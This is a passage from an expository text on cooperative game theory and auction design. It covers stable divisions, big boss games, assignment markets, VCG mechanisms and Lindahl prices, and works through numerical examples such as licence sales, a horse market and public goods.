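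The core of the three-firm game was a hexagon because two firms could not both reach their ceilings. Here all the buyers can reach theirs at once, at the seller's expense. Maniyar (2026) points out in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* that the substitutes condition is enough to make the full group's core a box. The proof is the same as for the remainder division, except that the M_i are upper limits on pay instead of the exact amounts. Submodularity is necessary only if every smaller group's core must also be a box.

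Because the stable divisions form a box, the seller can strike a bargain with each buyer without checking it against the other bargains, provided each buyer gets between zero and M_i. Also, if two divisions are stable, giving each buyer the larger of their two payments produces another stable division, as does giving each the smaller.

Dimitrov and Plaxton (2008), in *Buyer-Supplier Games*, study the reverse case, where one buyer is indispensable and many suppliers compete. One example is a company that buys links to connect its factories. They report that Garg and colleagues found the same connection for a class of these markets: one can combine stable divisions in this way if and only if the suppliers are substitutes.

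Suppose connecting three factories, A, B and C, is worth 20 to a company. Three suppliers each offer one link, the first from A to B at a cost of 2, the second from B to C at a cost of 3, and the third from A to C at a cost of 5. Any two links connect all three factories, so the cheapest network costs 5 and creates a surplus of 15. Without the first supplier, the network would cost 8, so that supplier's marginal contribution is 3. The second supplier's is 2 and the third's is 0. The company keeps 10 and pays each of the two suppliers it uses 5, the cost of the link that would have replaced theirs. The suppliers are substitutes because losing any two of them would lose the whole 15, more than their marginal contributions combined.

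### Big boss games

Cooperative game theorists also arrived at this structure. In 1988 Shigeo Muto and three colleagues introduced *big boss games*, in which nobody can make anything without the boss, extra members never reduce a coalition's worth, and the other participants, called weak players, are substitutes. Brânzei and colleagues call a game a *total* big boss game if this remains true whichever weak players are absent. They prove that these are exactly the games where weak players' contributions never rise, which is Ausubel and Milgrom's equivalence in different terms.

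Brânzei and colleagues apply it to the sale of information. A searcher can win 160 by finding a monster hidden in one of eight rooms. Each room has a three-digit binary number, and each of three informants knows one digit. The result depends on how many rooms the searcher may open:

| Informants | One room | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 120 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 160 | 160 |

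If the searcher may open three rooms, two digits are enough to find the monster, and the game is a total big boss game. When all three informants take part, any one of them is superfluous, so each earns nothing in any stable division. If only two took part, each could earn up to 40. If the searcher may open only one room, each digit doubles the chance of success, and the informants are far from substitutes. Each then has a marginal contribution of 80, and paying all three that amount would cost 240.

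The core of a big boss game is a box, and at its centre each weak player receives half of M_i. This division is both the tau-value and the nucleolus. In the core, a weak player receives at least 0 and at most M_i, while the boss receives at least v(N) minus the sum of the M_i and at most v(N). The boss's range is therefore as long as all the weak players' ranges combined, so the payments add up to v(N) when every player receives the midpoint of their range.

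The Shapley value is usually elsewhere. In the licence sale the main candidates are:

| | Seller | First buyer | Second buyer | Third buyer | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder division | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| Tau-value | 14 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | yes |
| Shapley value | 10.25 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 | no |

As in the glove game, the Shapley value pays a participant whom the full group does not need. Muto and colleagues proved that it never pays the boss more than the tau-value does, and that the two rules agree only if the game is convex. In a one-seller market of the kind Robles and Núñez study, convexity requires that buyers do not compete, so that the seller can make as much with each of them as if the others were absent. *Marginalism and Stability in Package Allocation Problems and Market Replicas* (Núñez and Robles, 2026) shows a similar limit for the Banzhaf value, which averages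 a participant's contributions with equal weight on every coalition. The Banzhaf value is stable exactly when the seller can efficiently give every buyer one of their favourite packages.

Guardiola and Meca (2025), in *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players in Big Boss*, choose the stable division closest to the Shapley value among those that pay every weak player the same fraction of their marginal contribution, M_i. In their example, the boss makes 56 alone, 111 with the first weak player, 136 with the second and 140 with both, so the weak players' marginal contributions are 4 and 29. The Shapley value gives the boss 106.5 and the weak players 10.5 and 23, which is unstable because the first weak player gets more than 4. The division they choose pays each weak player about 93% of M_i, which gives the boss 109.23 and the weak players 3.73 and 27.04.

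Guardiola and Meca prove that this fraction is never less than one half. If every weak player has a positive M_i, it equals one half only when the game is convex. The bound holds in a total big boss game because a weak player arrives after the boss in half of all orders and then adds at least M_i, so their Shapley value is at least half of M_i. In other big boss games, an individual weak player's Shapley value can be less than half of M_i, but Guardiola and Meca show that the boss always loses enough from switching to the Shapley value to keep the common fraction at one half or more.

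For the licence sale, the fraction is about 91%, which leaves the seller with 10.73. The Shapley value, adjusted to be stable, is much closer to the remainder division than to the centre of the core. However, the theory of stability gives no reason to prefer equal fractions or the shortest distance, so the result is better evidence about the Shapley value than an argument for paying 91%.

### The owner's worst stable outcome

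The remainder division pays every buyer their ceiling, so it leaves the seller with the least that any stable division allows, which may be nothing. For example, if a seller has three identical licences and the only two buyers value one at 10 and 8 respectively, the buyers don't compete. The remainder division is then (0, 10, 8), with the seller listed first. It is stable because the seller can make nothing alone, and with one buyer can make only the 10 or 8 which that buyer already receives.

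Maniyar describes a similar result in a real sale, the US government's 2016–17 auction of broadcast spectrum. The final stage assigned specific frequency blocks by a rule that leaves each bidder with their marginal contribution. Auction theorists favour this rule because it makes honest bidding each bidder's best policy. In an area covering DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin, T-Mobile had bid $3.5 million for its blocks and U.S. Cellular $8.7 million, and both paid nothing. The outcome was not stable, because Dish Network had offered about $237,000 for one of the blocks that U.S. Cellular received. Stability would have required the two winners together to pay only about $237,000 more, around 2% of what they had bid.

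Maniyar therefore looks for the most equal division in the core, counting the seller as a participant. One division is more equal than another with the same total, or *Lorenz dominates* it, if its poorest participant gets at least as much, its two poorest together get at least as much, and so on. For many pairs of divisions, neither dominates the other. For example, (7, 1, 2) is better than (5, 5, 0) for the poorest participant but worse for the two poorest together. A set of divisions therefore may not contain one that dominates all the others.

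When buyers are substitutes, the core always contains exactly one. Pay the seller some amount x, and pay each buyer x or M_i, whichever is smaller. Then choose x so that the payments add up:

x + the sum over all buyers of min(x, M_i) = v(N).

With marginal contributions of 10 and 8 and a total of 18, x is 6 and the division is (6, 6, 6). In another of Maniyar's examples, one buyer values a first good at 60, and two others value a second good at 40 and 30. The total is 100, the buyers' marginal contributions are 60, 10 and 0, and the remainder division is (30, 60, 10, 0). The most equal stable division is (45, 45, 10, 0). Only the first buyer receives less than in the remainder division, because the other two are already below the common level of 45. Giving them more would make the division unstable.

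This *levelled division* lies inside the box, so it is stable. It is also the most equal one. In any other stable division, someone receives more than their levelled amount. This person cannot be a buyer whose M_i is below x, since such a buyer's levelled amount is already the maximum, so they must receive more than x. Anyone who receives less than their levelled amount has less than x. Moving money from the first person to the second narrows the gap between them, and a series of such transfers, each making the division more equal, leads to the levelled division.

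The seller receives at least as much as any buyer, because every buyer's pay is capped below v(N) and the seller's is not. With n buyers, the seller therefore receives at least an equal share, v(N)/(n + 1). If the remainder is already at least as large as every buyer's M_i, levelling changes nothing. This happens in the sale of two licences to three buyers, where the seller keeps 10 and the best-paid buyer gets 5. The seller gains more from the third buyer than from levelling, since without that buyer the levelled division would be (6, 6, 6).

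Whether (6, 6, 6) is fairer than (0, 10, 8) depends on who the participants are. Maniyar argues that when the seller is a government, low revenue is a loss to the public. But a government acts for millions of people, so counting it as one participant alongside two telephone companies is a strange way to measure equality. Other stable divisions also have a claim to fairness. The tau-value and the Shapley value both give (9, 5, 4) here, which splits the gain from each sale equally between the seller and the buyer.

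Levelling also changes people's incentives beforehand. If the first buyer finds a better use for the licence, raising its value to them from 10 to 13, they gain the full 3 under the remainder division but only 1 under levelling. The remainder division gives the seller no reward for improving the licences and a strong incentive to withhold some. If the seller offered only one, the two buyers would compete for it and the seller would earn 8 instead of 0, although the total would fall from 18 to 10. Levelling weakens the incentive to withhold but does not remove it, since the seller would still earn 8 instead of 6.

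Maniyar also devises a bargaining procedure that leads to the levelled division. The seller proposes a division of the total, and the buyers respond in turn. A buyer who refuses still gets their goods but settles separately for the larger of two amounts. The first is the smaller of the buyer's M_i and z, the amount the seller proposed to keep. The second is what would remain if the seller took z and every other buyer took the smaller of z and their own M_i. Bargaining then continues with the remaining buyers.

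Suppose the total is 100 and two buyers have marginal contributions of 60 and 20, so the common level is 40. If the seller asks for 60, the first buyer can refuse and take 60 under the first claim. If the seller asks for 30, the first buyer can take 100 − 30 − 20 = 50 under the second. Both claims equal 40 only when the seller asks for 40. Maniyar proves that every equilibrium of this procedure in which the players do not randomize produces the levelled division, which here is (40, 40, 20).

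The two claims meet at the common level because of how Maniyar defined them, so the theorem does not imply that ordinary bargaining would end there. The procedure also requires everyone to know the buyers' marginal contributions in advance. If the seller has to ask the buyers for their values, buyers who would lose pay under levelling have a reason to misstate theirs.

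## Two-sided matching markets

With several sellers, no participant is indispensable, so nobody is the obvious person to keep what remains after the others receive their full M_i. Shapley and Shubik analysed the simplest such market in *The Assignment Game I* (1971).

Each seller owns one item, such as a house, and each buyer wants only one. The items may differ, and buyers may disagree about which is best. If a buyer values a house at 10 and its owner values it at 2, their *joint gain* from trading is 8 at any price. If the owner values it more than the buyer does, they don't trade and the joint gain is zero. A *matching* pairs buyers with sellers, with nobody in more than one pair. In the *assignment game*, the worth of a coalition is the largest total gain from any matching of its members.

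Suppose two buyers and two sellers have these joint gains:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Buyer 2 | 7 | 4 |

The best matching pairs buyer 1 with seller B and buyer 2 with seller A, for a total gain of 13. Buyer 1 and seller A have the largest single gain, 8, but matching them leaves buyer 2 and seller B with a gain of only 4, for a total of 12. The other three would make 7 without buyer 1 and 8 without buyer 2, so the buyers' marginal contributions are 6 and 5. The other three would make 6 without seller A and 8 without seller B, so the sellers' marginal contributions are 7 and 5. The four marginal contributions add up to 23, which is 10 more than the market creates.

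### Stable divisions and competitive prices

A coalition can only make money through pairs of its members. If every buyer and seller together receive at least their joint gain, no larger coalition can do better by leaving either. Write x_i for buyer i's payment, y_j for seller j's, and g_ij for their joint gain. A division is then stable if no payment is negative, the payments sum to v(N), and

x_i + y_j ≥ g_ij for every buyer i and seller j.

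Shapley and Shubik show that such a division always exists by using linear programming, the theory of maximizing or minimizing a sum under linear constraints. They compare two problems:

- Choose what fraction of their time each buyer spends with each seller, so that nobody works more than full time and the total gain is as large as possible.
- Choose payments that are not negative and give every pair at least its joint gain, so that the total paid is as small as possible.

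Splitting time between partners doesn't help in the first problem, because any such timetable is at best an average of ordinary matchings. For example, if both buyers divide their time equally between the two sellers, they make 12.5, halfway between 12 and 13. The answer to the first problem is therefore v(N). The second problem is the *dual* of the first, so by the duality theorem of linear programming the two answers are equal. Some list of payments therefore satisfies every pair and adds up to exactly v(N), which makes it a stable division.

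The argument depends on the market having two sides. In the earlier game where any two of three people can seize a prize of 3, anyone can pair with anyone. If each pair works half the time, the three pairs make 4.5 in total. If nobody splits their time, only one pair can form, and it makes 3. The game therefore has no stable division.

In a stable division, each pair in the best matching receives exactly its joint gain, and anyone without a partner receives nothing. Otherwise the payments would add up to more than v(N). In the example, buyer 1 and seller B share 6, and buyer 2 and seller A share 7. Buyer 1 and seller A must together receive at least 8, and buyer 2 and seller B at least 4, so buyer 1 gets between 1 and 2 more than buyer 2.

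The stable divisions are exactly those produced by *competitive* prices, which balance supply and demand. Suppose the sellers have no use for their items, so each seller's payment is the price. If A charges 4.5 and B charges 2, buyer 1 would gain 3.5 from A's item and 4 from B's, while buyer 2 would gain 2.5 from A's and 2 from B's. Buyer 1 therefore prefers B's item and buyer 2 prefers A's, so both items sell. Competitive prices produce the stable divisions because the stability condition can be rewritten as x_i ≥ g_ij − y_j, which means that no buyer could gain more by choosing another item at its posted price.

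The competitive price of B can be anywhere from 0 to 5, but the price of A is always 2 to 3 higher. Shapley and Shubik find this pattern in many markets. Competition among the buyers and among the sellers fixes their positions relative to others on the same side fairly closely, but leaves much of the split between the two sides undetermined.

### Paying one side in full

In 1962 Shapley proved that participants on the same side of an assignment game are substitutes and those on opposite sides are complements. Adding another buyer to a coalition never raises what a buyer contributes to it, and adding another seller never lowers it. For example, buyer 1 adds 8 to a coalition of the two sellers, but only 6 if buyer 2 is already in it. Buyer 1 adds 1 to a coalition of buyer 2 and seller A, but 6 if seller B is also in it.

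If sellers A and B merged into one firm, the results for markets with one indispensable seller would apply. Because the buyers are substitutes, they could receive 6 and 5, and the firm could keep the remaining 2. But A and B are separate, and each could leave with a buyer, so it isn't obvious that they can split the 2 in a way that leaves no seller and buyer better off leaving together.

Adding a seller C who can trade only with buyer 1, for a joint gain of 6, shows that buyer 1 can receive 6 in a stable division. If buyer 1 trades with C, the others make 7, so the total is still 13. Since the maximum total is the same with or without C, every stable division pays C nothing. Buyer 1 and C must receive at least 6 between them, so buyer 1 gets at least 6, which is also the most that stability allows. The enlarged market is an assignment game too, so it has a stable division, and this division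 remains stable if C leaves. The same argument works for any participant i, with an extra partner whose joint gain with i is M_i.

Each buyer can therefore receive M_i in some stable division. Two such divisions can be combined by giving each buyer the larger of their two payments and each seller the smaller. For any buyer and seller, the division that the seller's smaller payment came from gave the pair at least its joint gain. The buyer now gets at least as much as in that division, so the pair still receives at least its joint gain. The total doesn't change, because two partners share the same gain in both divisions, so the buyer's larger payment goes with the seller's smaller one. Repeating this step gives one stable division in which every buyer receives M_i. Exchanging the roles of buyers and sellers gives another in which every seller does.

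Gabrielle Demange (1982) and Herman Leonard (1983) showed that the most a participant can receive in the core of an assignment game is their marginal contribution (van den Brink, Núñez and colleagues, 2025, *Reconciling marginalism with the core in two-sided markets with money*). The least a participant can receive is what they would add to the market if their partner were absent. Without seller B, for instance, buyer 1 would raise the total from 7 to 8, so buyer 1 always gets at least 1.

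For the two buyers and two sellers, the main candidates are:

| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Seller A | Seller B | Total | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marginal contributions | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 23 | no |
| Best for buyers | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 13 | yes |
| Best for sellers | 1 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 13 | yes |
| Midpoint | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 13 | yes |
| Shapley value | 3.58 | 2.75 | 4.08 | 2.58 | 13 | no |

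The midpoint is the average of the two extreme divisions. G. L. Thompson proposed it in 1981 as the *fair-division point*, and it equals the tau-value in every assignment game. The Shapley value is close to the midpoint here, but it gives buyer 1 and seller A a total of only 7.67, and they could make 8 by trading with each other.

### The range of prices and the deficit

In an assignment game, the marginal contributions M_i add up to v(N) exactly when there is only one stable division, meaning that the core is a single point. If a division pays everyone on both sides their full M_i, the M_i add up to v(N) and the core is a single point. Conversely, if the core is a single point, the best stable division for buyers is also the best for sellers, so everyone receives M_i.

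Shapley and Shubik give an example with three sellers and three buyers. One seller can make 2 with either of two buyers, and the remaining buyer can make 2 with either of the other two sellers. The seller with two rival buyers gets 2, the buyer with two rival sellers gets 2, and the other four people get nothing. The example consists of two copies of the market with one glove too many, the first with a surplus buyer and the second with a surplus seller.

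When several divisions are stable, the deficit depends on how far prices can vary. Paying a buyer M_i means charging the lowest competitive price for their item, and paying its seller in full means handing over the highest. Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2022), in *When Walras meets Vickrey*, show that the deficit is the sum of these differences over all the items sold. In the example, A's price can be anywhere from 2 to 7 and B's anywhere from 0 to 5, which accounts for the excess of 10. (An organiser who relies on these payments to learn traders' private values has to cover the same deficit.)

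The deficit can be small in a market with close competition. Shapley and Shubik revisit a horse market that the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk described in the nineteenth century. It has eight sellers, ten buyers and identical horses. Five horses are sold, for a total gain of $57, and the price must be between $21 and $21.50. The marginal contributions add up to $59.50, which exceeds the total gain by only 50 cents per horse sold.

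Delacrétaz and colleagues extend the result to people who buy and sell at the same time. In their example, Leon owns a book and William owns a stamp collection. Leon values the book at 5 and the stamps at 7, while William values them at 3 and 2, and neither has any use for a second object. If they swap, the total value rises from 7 to 10, and their marginal contributions are 8 and 5. At competitive prices, the book can cost at most 1 more than the stamps, and the stamps at most 2 more than the book. At the prices best for Leon, he gets the stamps and 1 in cash, worth 8 to him. At the prices best for William, he gets the book and 2 in cash, worth 5 to him. No competitive prices give both men their marginal contributions, because these add up to 13 and the swap produces only 10, so paying both in full would leave a deficit of 3.

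### When one side trades several units

Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford (1982) studied markets where each worker takes one job but a firm may hire several workers. They showed that stable wages exist if workers are substitutes for every firm, meaning that a rise in one worker's wage never makes a firm want to drop another whose wage has not changed.

Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, applied the gross substitutes condition to buyers who want several goods. They showed that competitive prices exist if the goods are substitutes for every buyer. If the goods are not substitutes for some buyer, it is always possible to add other buyers, who each want only one good, so that the resulting market has no competitive prices.

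They also show that when goods are substitutes, the highest competitive price of a good is the amount by which the total would fall if that good disappeared, and the lowest is the amount by which the total would rise if the market had a second copy. So when all goods sell at their highest competitive prices, every seller who owns a single good and has no use for it still receives M_i in full.

Buyers who take several goods lose this guarantee. In an example from Delacrétaz and colleagues, a buyer values one object at 5, another at 7, and the pair at 12. Their owner values them at 3 and 2 separately but at only 4 together. The total value is 12 if the buyer takes both and 4 without the buyer, so the buyer's marginal contribution is 8. The buyer would gain 8 by paying 4 for the pair. But if each object has its own price, the owner will sell the first only for at least 3 and the second only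 for at least 2. The buyer therefore pays at least 5 and gains at most 7.

Paying 4 for the pair is still stable, because the owner can't do better alone. That can change if the two objects are workers who each choose their own employer. For example, one firm might make 5 with the first worker, 7 with the second and 12 with both, while a rival would make 3, 2 and 4. The first firm should hire both workers, and its marginal contribution is again 8. The rival adds nothing to the total, so it gets nothing in a stable division. The workers must then receive at least the 3 and 2 they could make with the rival. This leaves the first firm with at most 7, so no stable division pays it M_i.

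Both workers together would create only 4 at the rival, but each can threaten to go there alone, and these separate threats are worth 5 in total. A union that bargained for both could threaten only the joint move, worth 4, so a stable division could then pay the first firm 8. This problem doesn't arise when everyone trades a single unit. Separate sellers can then always divide what the buyers leave without giving any pair a reason to break away.

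Even with one seller, several buyers can fall short of their marginal contributions at the same time. Robles and Núñez give an example in which two buyers want up to two objects each and value them as follows:

| | First object | Second object | Third object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Buyer 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The best allocation gives the first object to buyer 2 and the other two to buyer 1, for a total of 19. The buyers' marginal contributions are 7 and 5, and paying them these amounts and the seller the remaining 7 is stable. Buyer 1 would then pay 2 for two objects. But buyer 2 can take another object and would want the second at any price below 1 and the third at any price below 2, so buyer 1 must pay at least 3 at competitive prices. The lowest competitive prices are 6, 1 and 2, which leave the buyers with gains of 6 and 4, each 1 less than the buyer's marginal contribution.

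Buyer 2 has room for only one of the two objects that buyer 1 takes, so buyer 1 deprives buyer 2 of just 2. Competitive prices must discourage buyer 2 from taking either object, so buyer 1 pays as if buyer 2 had lost both. A seller who can set a different package price for each buyer avoids this by asking buyer 1 for 2 and buyer 2 for 5.

Competitive prices never give a buyer more than M_i, because the divisions they produce are stable. Outside the assignment game, however, the core can also contain divisions that no competitive prices produce. Massó and Neme (2014), in *On Cooperative Solutions of a Generalized Assignment Game*, attribute some of the difference to the strict assumption that a coalition rejecting a division must give up all its trades with outsiders. But a seller could often take one item away from a customer and still sell them the rest. When Massó and Neme allow coalitions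 to keep such trades, only the competitive divisions remain stable in a market with two copies of every trader and good. The core itself approaches the competitive divisions only as the number of copies grows.

### Pay for a buyer who doesn't trade

Suppose one seller has an item that buyer 1 values at 1 and buyer 2 values at 2. Buyer 2 should get it, and the total value is 2 whether or not buyer 1 takes part. Without buyer 1, the seller and buyer 2 could agree on any price from 0 to 2. With buyer 1 there, the price must be at least 1. Van den Brink and colleagues take up the argument that buyer 1 has leverage because their presence strengthens the seller's position. Any rule that rewards contributions to smaller coalitions also pays buyer 1 something, since buyer 1 and the seller could make 1 together. The Shapley value gives buyer 1 a sixth, as it gave each left-glove owner in the glove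 game. In the core, buyer 1 again gets nothing, because the seller and buyer 2 can make the full 2 without them.

Shapley and Shubik had raised the same difficulty about the horse market. The buyer with the sixth-highest valuation, $21, buys no horse but keeps the price from falling below $21. If that buyer left, the price could fall to $20, which would cost each of the five sellers who trade up to $1.50, or $7.50 in total. Shapley and Shubik ask what this service is worth. A buyer who expects to earn nothing loses nothing by leaving, so the threat to leave is easy to believe, while the buyers with the most to gain from trading are in a much weaker position to make it.

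But whatever the sellers gain from the sixth buyer's presence, the other buyers lose. The sellers might pay the sixth buyer to attend, but the five buyers who trade would have just as much reason to pay that buyer to stay away. The sixth buyer can shift money between the two sides of the market but adds nothing to the $57, so a marginal contribution of zero accurately measures what the whole group gains. The sixth buyer can profit from this leverage only by selling their attendance before trading starts. Shapley and Shubik note that rules against collusion or the cost of bargaining may prevent such deals. In those markets, the core's payoff of zero is the better forecast.

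Van den Brink and colleagues look for markets where rules based on contributions are stable. They consider a version of the Shapley value that averages a buyer's contributions over groups of buyers, with all the sellers already present, and pays the buyer half the average. It treats sellers the same way. They prove that this rule is stable if the best matching gives everyone a partner with whom they could make the most. The Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight, is stable exactly when the market also meets a second condition: a matched pair and any other buyer and seller could never raise their combined gain by exchanging partners. The ordinary Shapley value is stable in those markets too.

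However, the first condition excludes the disputed cases. Someone without a partner makes nothing, so the condition holds for them only if they couldn't make anything with anyone. Buyer 1 could make 1 with the seller, and the sixth horse buyer could trade profitably with any of the five active sellers. Where the condition holds, a buyer who doesn't trade has no bargaining power that a payment could reward.

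## Collecting the payments when values are private

So far, we have assumed that everyone knows what every coalition could make. But a seller with two licences may not know what they are worth to the buyers, and buyers who must pay whatever they say a licence is worth will understate its value. If every participant i receives their marginal contribution M_i, they have no reason to lie.

A participant who is paid M_i and cannot change v(N without i) can gain only by raising the total, as with investments made before bargaining. A buyer who only reports their own values is in this position, because those values don't affect what the others could make alone.

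### Reports, outcome and charges

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism* puts this idea into practice. William Vickrey designed an auction of this kind in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the approach for public goods in the early 1970s. The mechanism has three steps:

1. Each participant reports what each possible outcome is worth to them.
2. The organiser chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value.
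3. Each participant pays the loss that their presence causes to the others. This is the most the others could have had without that participant, minus what they get from the chosen outcome, according to their own reports.

In the earlier licence sale, three buyers value a licence at 10, 8 and 5. If they report these values, the first two buyers get the licences:

| Buyer | Others' best total without this buyer | Others' total in the chosen outcome | Charge | Payoff |
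|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 15 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Each buyer's payoff is their marginal contribution, and the seller collects 10. This remainder division is stable here because the buyers are substitutes.

None of them would gain by lying. The first buyer, who values a licence at 10, gets one for 5 by reporting anything above 5 and gets none by reporting less. The third buyer, who values a licence at 5, would have to report more than 8 to win one and would then pay 8 for it.

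For a single item, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If there are several identical units and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before, a bidder who wins two units pays the sum of the two highest losing bids from the other bidders. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, those bids are 12 and 11, so the bidder pays 23.

*The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) describes how Facebook and Google used the mechanism to sell advertising. Suppose a web page has two slots that attract 100 and 60 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 5, 3 and 1. The first advertiser gets the better slot and the second gets the other. Without the first advertiser, the other two would move up and receive clicks worth 300 + 60 = 360 to them instead of 180, so the first advertiser pays the difference, 180.

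The seller can collect this amount without predicting the number of clicks. It can charge the first advertiser 3 for each click on the better slot and refund 2 for each click on the other, which comes to 300 − 120 = 180. In 2002 Google considered switching its search advertising to VCG but shelved the idea, partly because the rule was harder to explain to advertisers. In 2012 it introduced a version for ads that match the text of a web page.

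### Why honest reports are best

To prove that honesty is always best, write u_i(a) for what outcome a is really worth to participant i, and r_j(a) for what another participant j reports that it is worth. Let h_i be the most the others could have without i, according to their reports. If the organiser chooses a, participant i pays h_i minus the others' reported values for a, and is left with

u_i(a) + the sum of r_j(a) over everyone else − h_i.

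Participant i's report can change the outcome a but not h_i, so i wants the outcome that makes the rest of the expression as large as possible. If i reports honestly, the organiser chooses that outcome, because the organiser maximizes the same sum. Honest reporting is therefore a *dominant* strategy, meaning that no other report gives i a better result, whatever the others report.

If everyone is honest, the first two terms add up to v(N), and h_i is v(N without i). Participant i's payoff is therefore M_i.

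Since honesty is best whatever the others do, bidders have no reason to spend money learning about their rivals. Ausubel and Milgrom regard such spending as pure waste for society. But the proof that honesty is best covers only a participant who acts alone and under one name, and some groups can gain by lying together.

### Whether another rule could do the same

The proof still works if h_i is any other amount that depends only on the others' reports. Mechanisms that charge participants this way are called *Groves mechanisms*, and VCG is one of them. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that only Groves mechanisms both give participants dominant strategies and produce efficient outcomes.

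Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended this result to cases where the organiser can rule out some values in advance. The remaining possibilities must be *smoothly connected*, meaning a participant's values could change smoothly from any possible list to any other without passing through an impossible one. Ausubel and Milgrom's version of the theorem adds two conditions: a participant might value everything at zero, and losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything. Under these conditions, VCG is the only mechanism that remains.

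To see why, suppose the first buyer in the licence sale could have any value from 0 to 10, while the others still report 8 and 5. An efficient mechanism gives the first buyer a licence whenever their value is above 5. The price must be the same for every winning report, or the buyer would choose the one with the lowest price. At a price of 6, a buyer with a value of 5.5 would prefer to lose, and at a price of 4, a buyer with a value of 4.5 would exaggerate to win. The price must therefore be 5, which leaves a buyer who values the licence at 10 with exactly M_i.

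The argument fails if there are gaps between the possible values. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives an example in which bidder 1 wants only one of two items, A or B. The seller knows that bidder 1 values that item at 4 or more, but not which item it is. Bidder 2 offers 3 for B, and bidder 3 offers 1 for A. Bidder 1 should always get the item they want, and VCG would charge them 1 for A or 3 for B. A flat price of 4 for either item also gives bidder 1 no reason to lie, and it earns the seller more.

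The flat price would fail if bidder 1 could value both items. A bidder who valued A at 5 and B at 6 would choose B, gaining 1 more than from A but reducing the other bidders' total value by 2. If every value in between is possible, B must cost exactly 2 more than A, as it does under VCG.

Even without gaps, a seller who can rule out low values may be able to charge more than VCG does. The *weakest-type mechanism*, which Prasad and colleagues generalize, compares the outcome with what would happen if participant i had whichever possible values would add least to the total, rather than with what would happen if i stayed away. If the seller knows that the first buyer values a licence at 7 or more, it can charge that buyer 7 instead of 5. The organiser therefore has to leave i with the full M_i only if i's possible values include some that would add nothing to the total.

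### Private information on every side

The licence sale balances its budget because the seller has no use for the licences, everyone knows this, and the seller can keep what the buyers pay. If instead only the seller knows what the licences are worth to them, the seller also needs a reason to report that value honestly. When the seller truthfully reports a value of zero, VCG pays them their full marginal contribution of 18. The buyers still pay only 10, so the organiser has to cover the remaining 8.

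If the M_i add up to more than v(N), outside money has to cover the difference. Vickrey pointed out in 1961 that a marketing agency using his scheme on both sides of a market would pay suppliers more than it collected from purchasers.

With one buyer and one seller, the deficit can be as large as the whole gain from trade, as Delacrétaz and colleagues note in their work on market prices. If the buyer values a house at 10 and the owner values it at 2, the buyer pays 2 and the owner receives 10. Each gains 8, but the trade creates only 8 in total, so the deficit is 8.

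Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2025), in *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship*, give an example with a public good. Erik can write a paper at a cost of 4. Reading it would be worth 3 to Paul and 2 to William, so writing it creates 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Neither reader's value covers the cost alone, and nobody else can write the paper, so nothing happens if any of the three is missing. Each marginal contribution is therefore 1:

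| | Value or cost | VCG payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | values the paper at 3 | pays 2 | 1 |
| William | values the paper at 2 | pays 1 | 1 |
| Erik | bears a cost of 4 | receives 5 | 1 |

Paul pays 2 because William and Erik would lose 4 − 2 = 2 by producing the paper without his money. This is also the lowest value Paul could report without stopping the project. Similarly, Erik receives 5, the highest cost he could report without stopping it. The readers pay 3 in total, which leaves a deficit of 2. This deficit equals the sum of the three marginal contributions minus the total gain.

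If everyone knew Erik's cost, he would need only 4, but the readers would still pay only 3. The readers' marginal contributions add up to 2 and the total gain is 1, which leaves Erik with −1. He is in the same position as the owner who had to pay two indispensable assistants.

The problem would disappear if Erik instead sold copies of a book, with the first copy costing him 1 and the second 2. Suppose Paul values a copy at 3 and William at 4. If either stayed away, Erik would save the 2 that the second copy costs, so each pays 2. Together they pay 4, which covers the cost of 3. With the paper, Erik saves nothing if a reader leaves. Each reader pays only the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover, and the two payments don't add up to the whole cost.

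Changing the charges cannot remove the deficit when all sides have private information. Delacrétaz and colleagues note that VCG has the smallest deficit of any mechanism with efficient outcomes, dominant strategies and voluntary participation.

### Personal prices

The same deficit appears in an older theory of public goods. In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each person a different price for a public good. *Lindahl prices* assign each person a price for each possible outcome, set so that everyone, including the producer, would choose the same outcome. The producer receives the sum of what the others pay, so the budget always balances.

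For the paper, Paul's price can be at most 3 and William's at most 2, and together they must pay at least 4. The possible prices form a triangle with these corners:

| Paul pays | William pays | The writer receives | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Paul |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | William |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | the writer |

VCG charges Paul his price from the first row and William his price from the second, and pays the writer the revenue from the third. These amounts don't balance, although the amounts within each row do.

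Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite set of outcomes. Each participant's VCG charge is the lowest Lindahl price they could pay for the chosen outcome, and the firm's VCG payment is the most it could receive at Lindahl prices.

This is because, under any Lindahl prices, the firm and everyone except i must together receive at least v(N without i). Otherwise, one of them would prefer the outcome that is best without i. That leaves at most M_i for i. Participant i receives exactly M_i when everyone else's price for each outcome is their full value and i's price is i's value minus M_i, or zero if that would be negative. For Paul, this gives the prices in the first row of the table.

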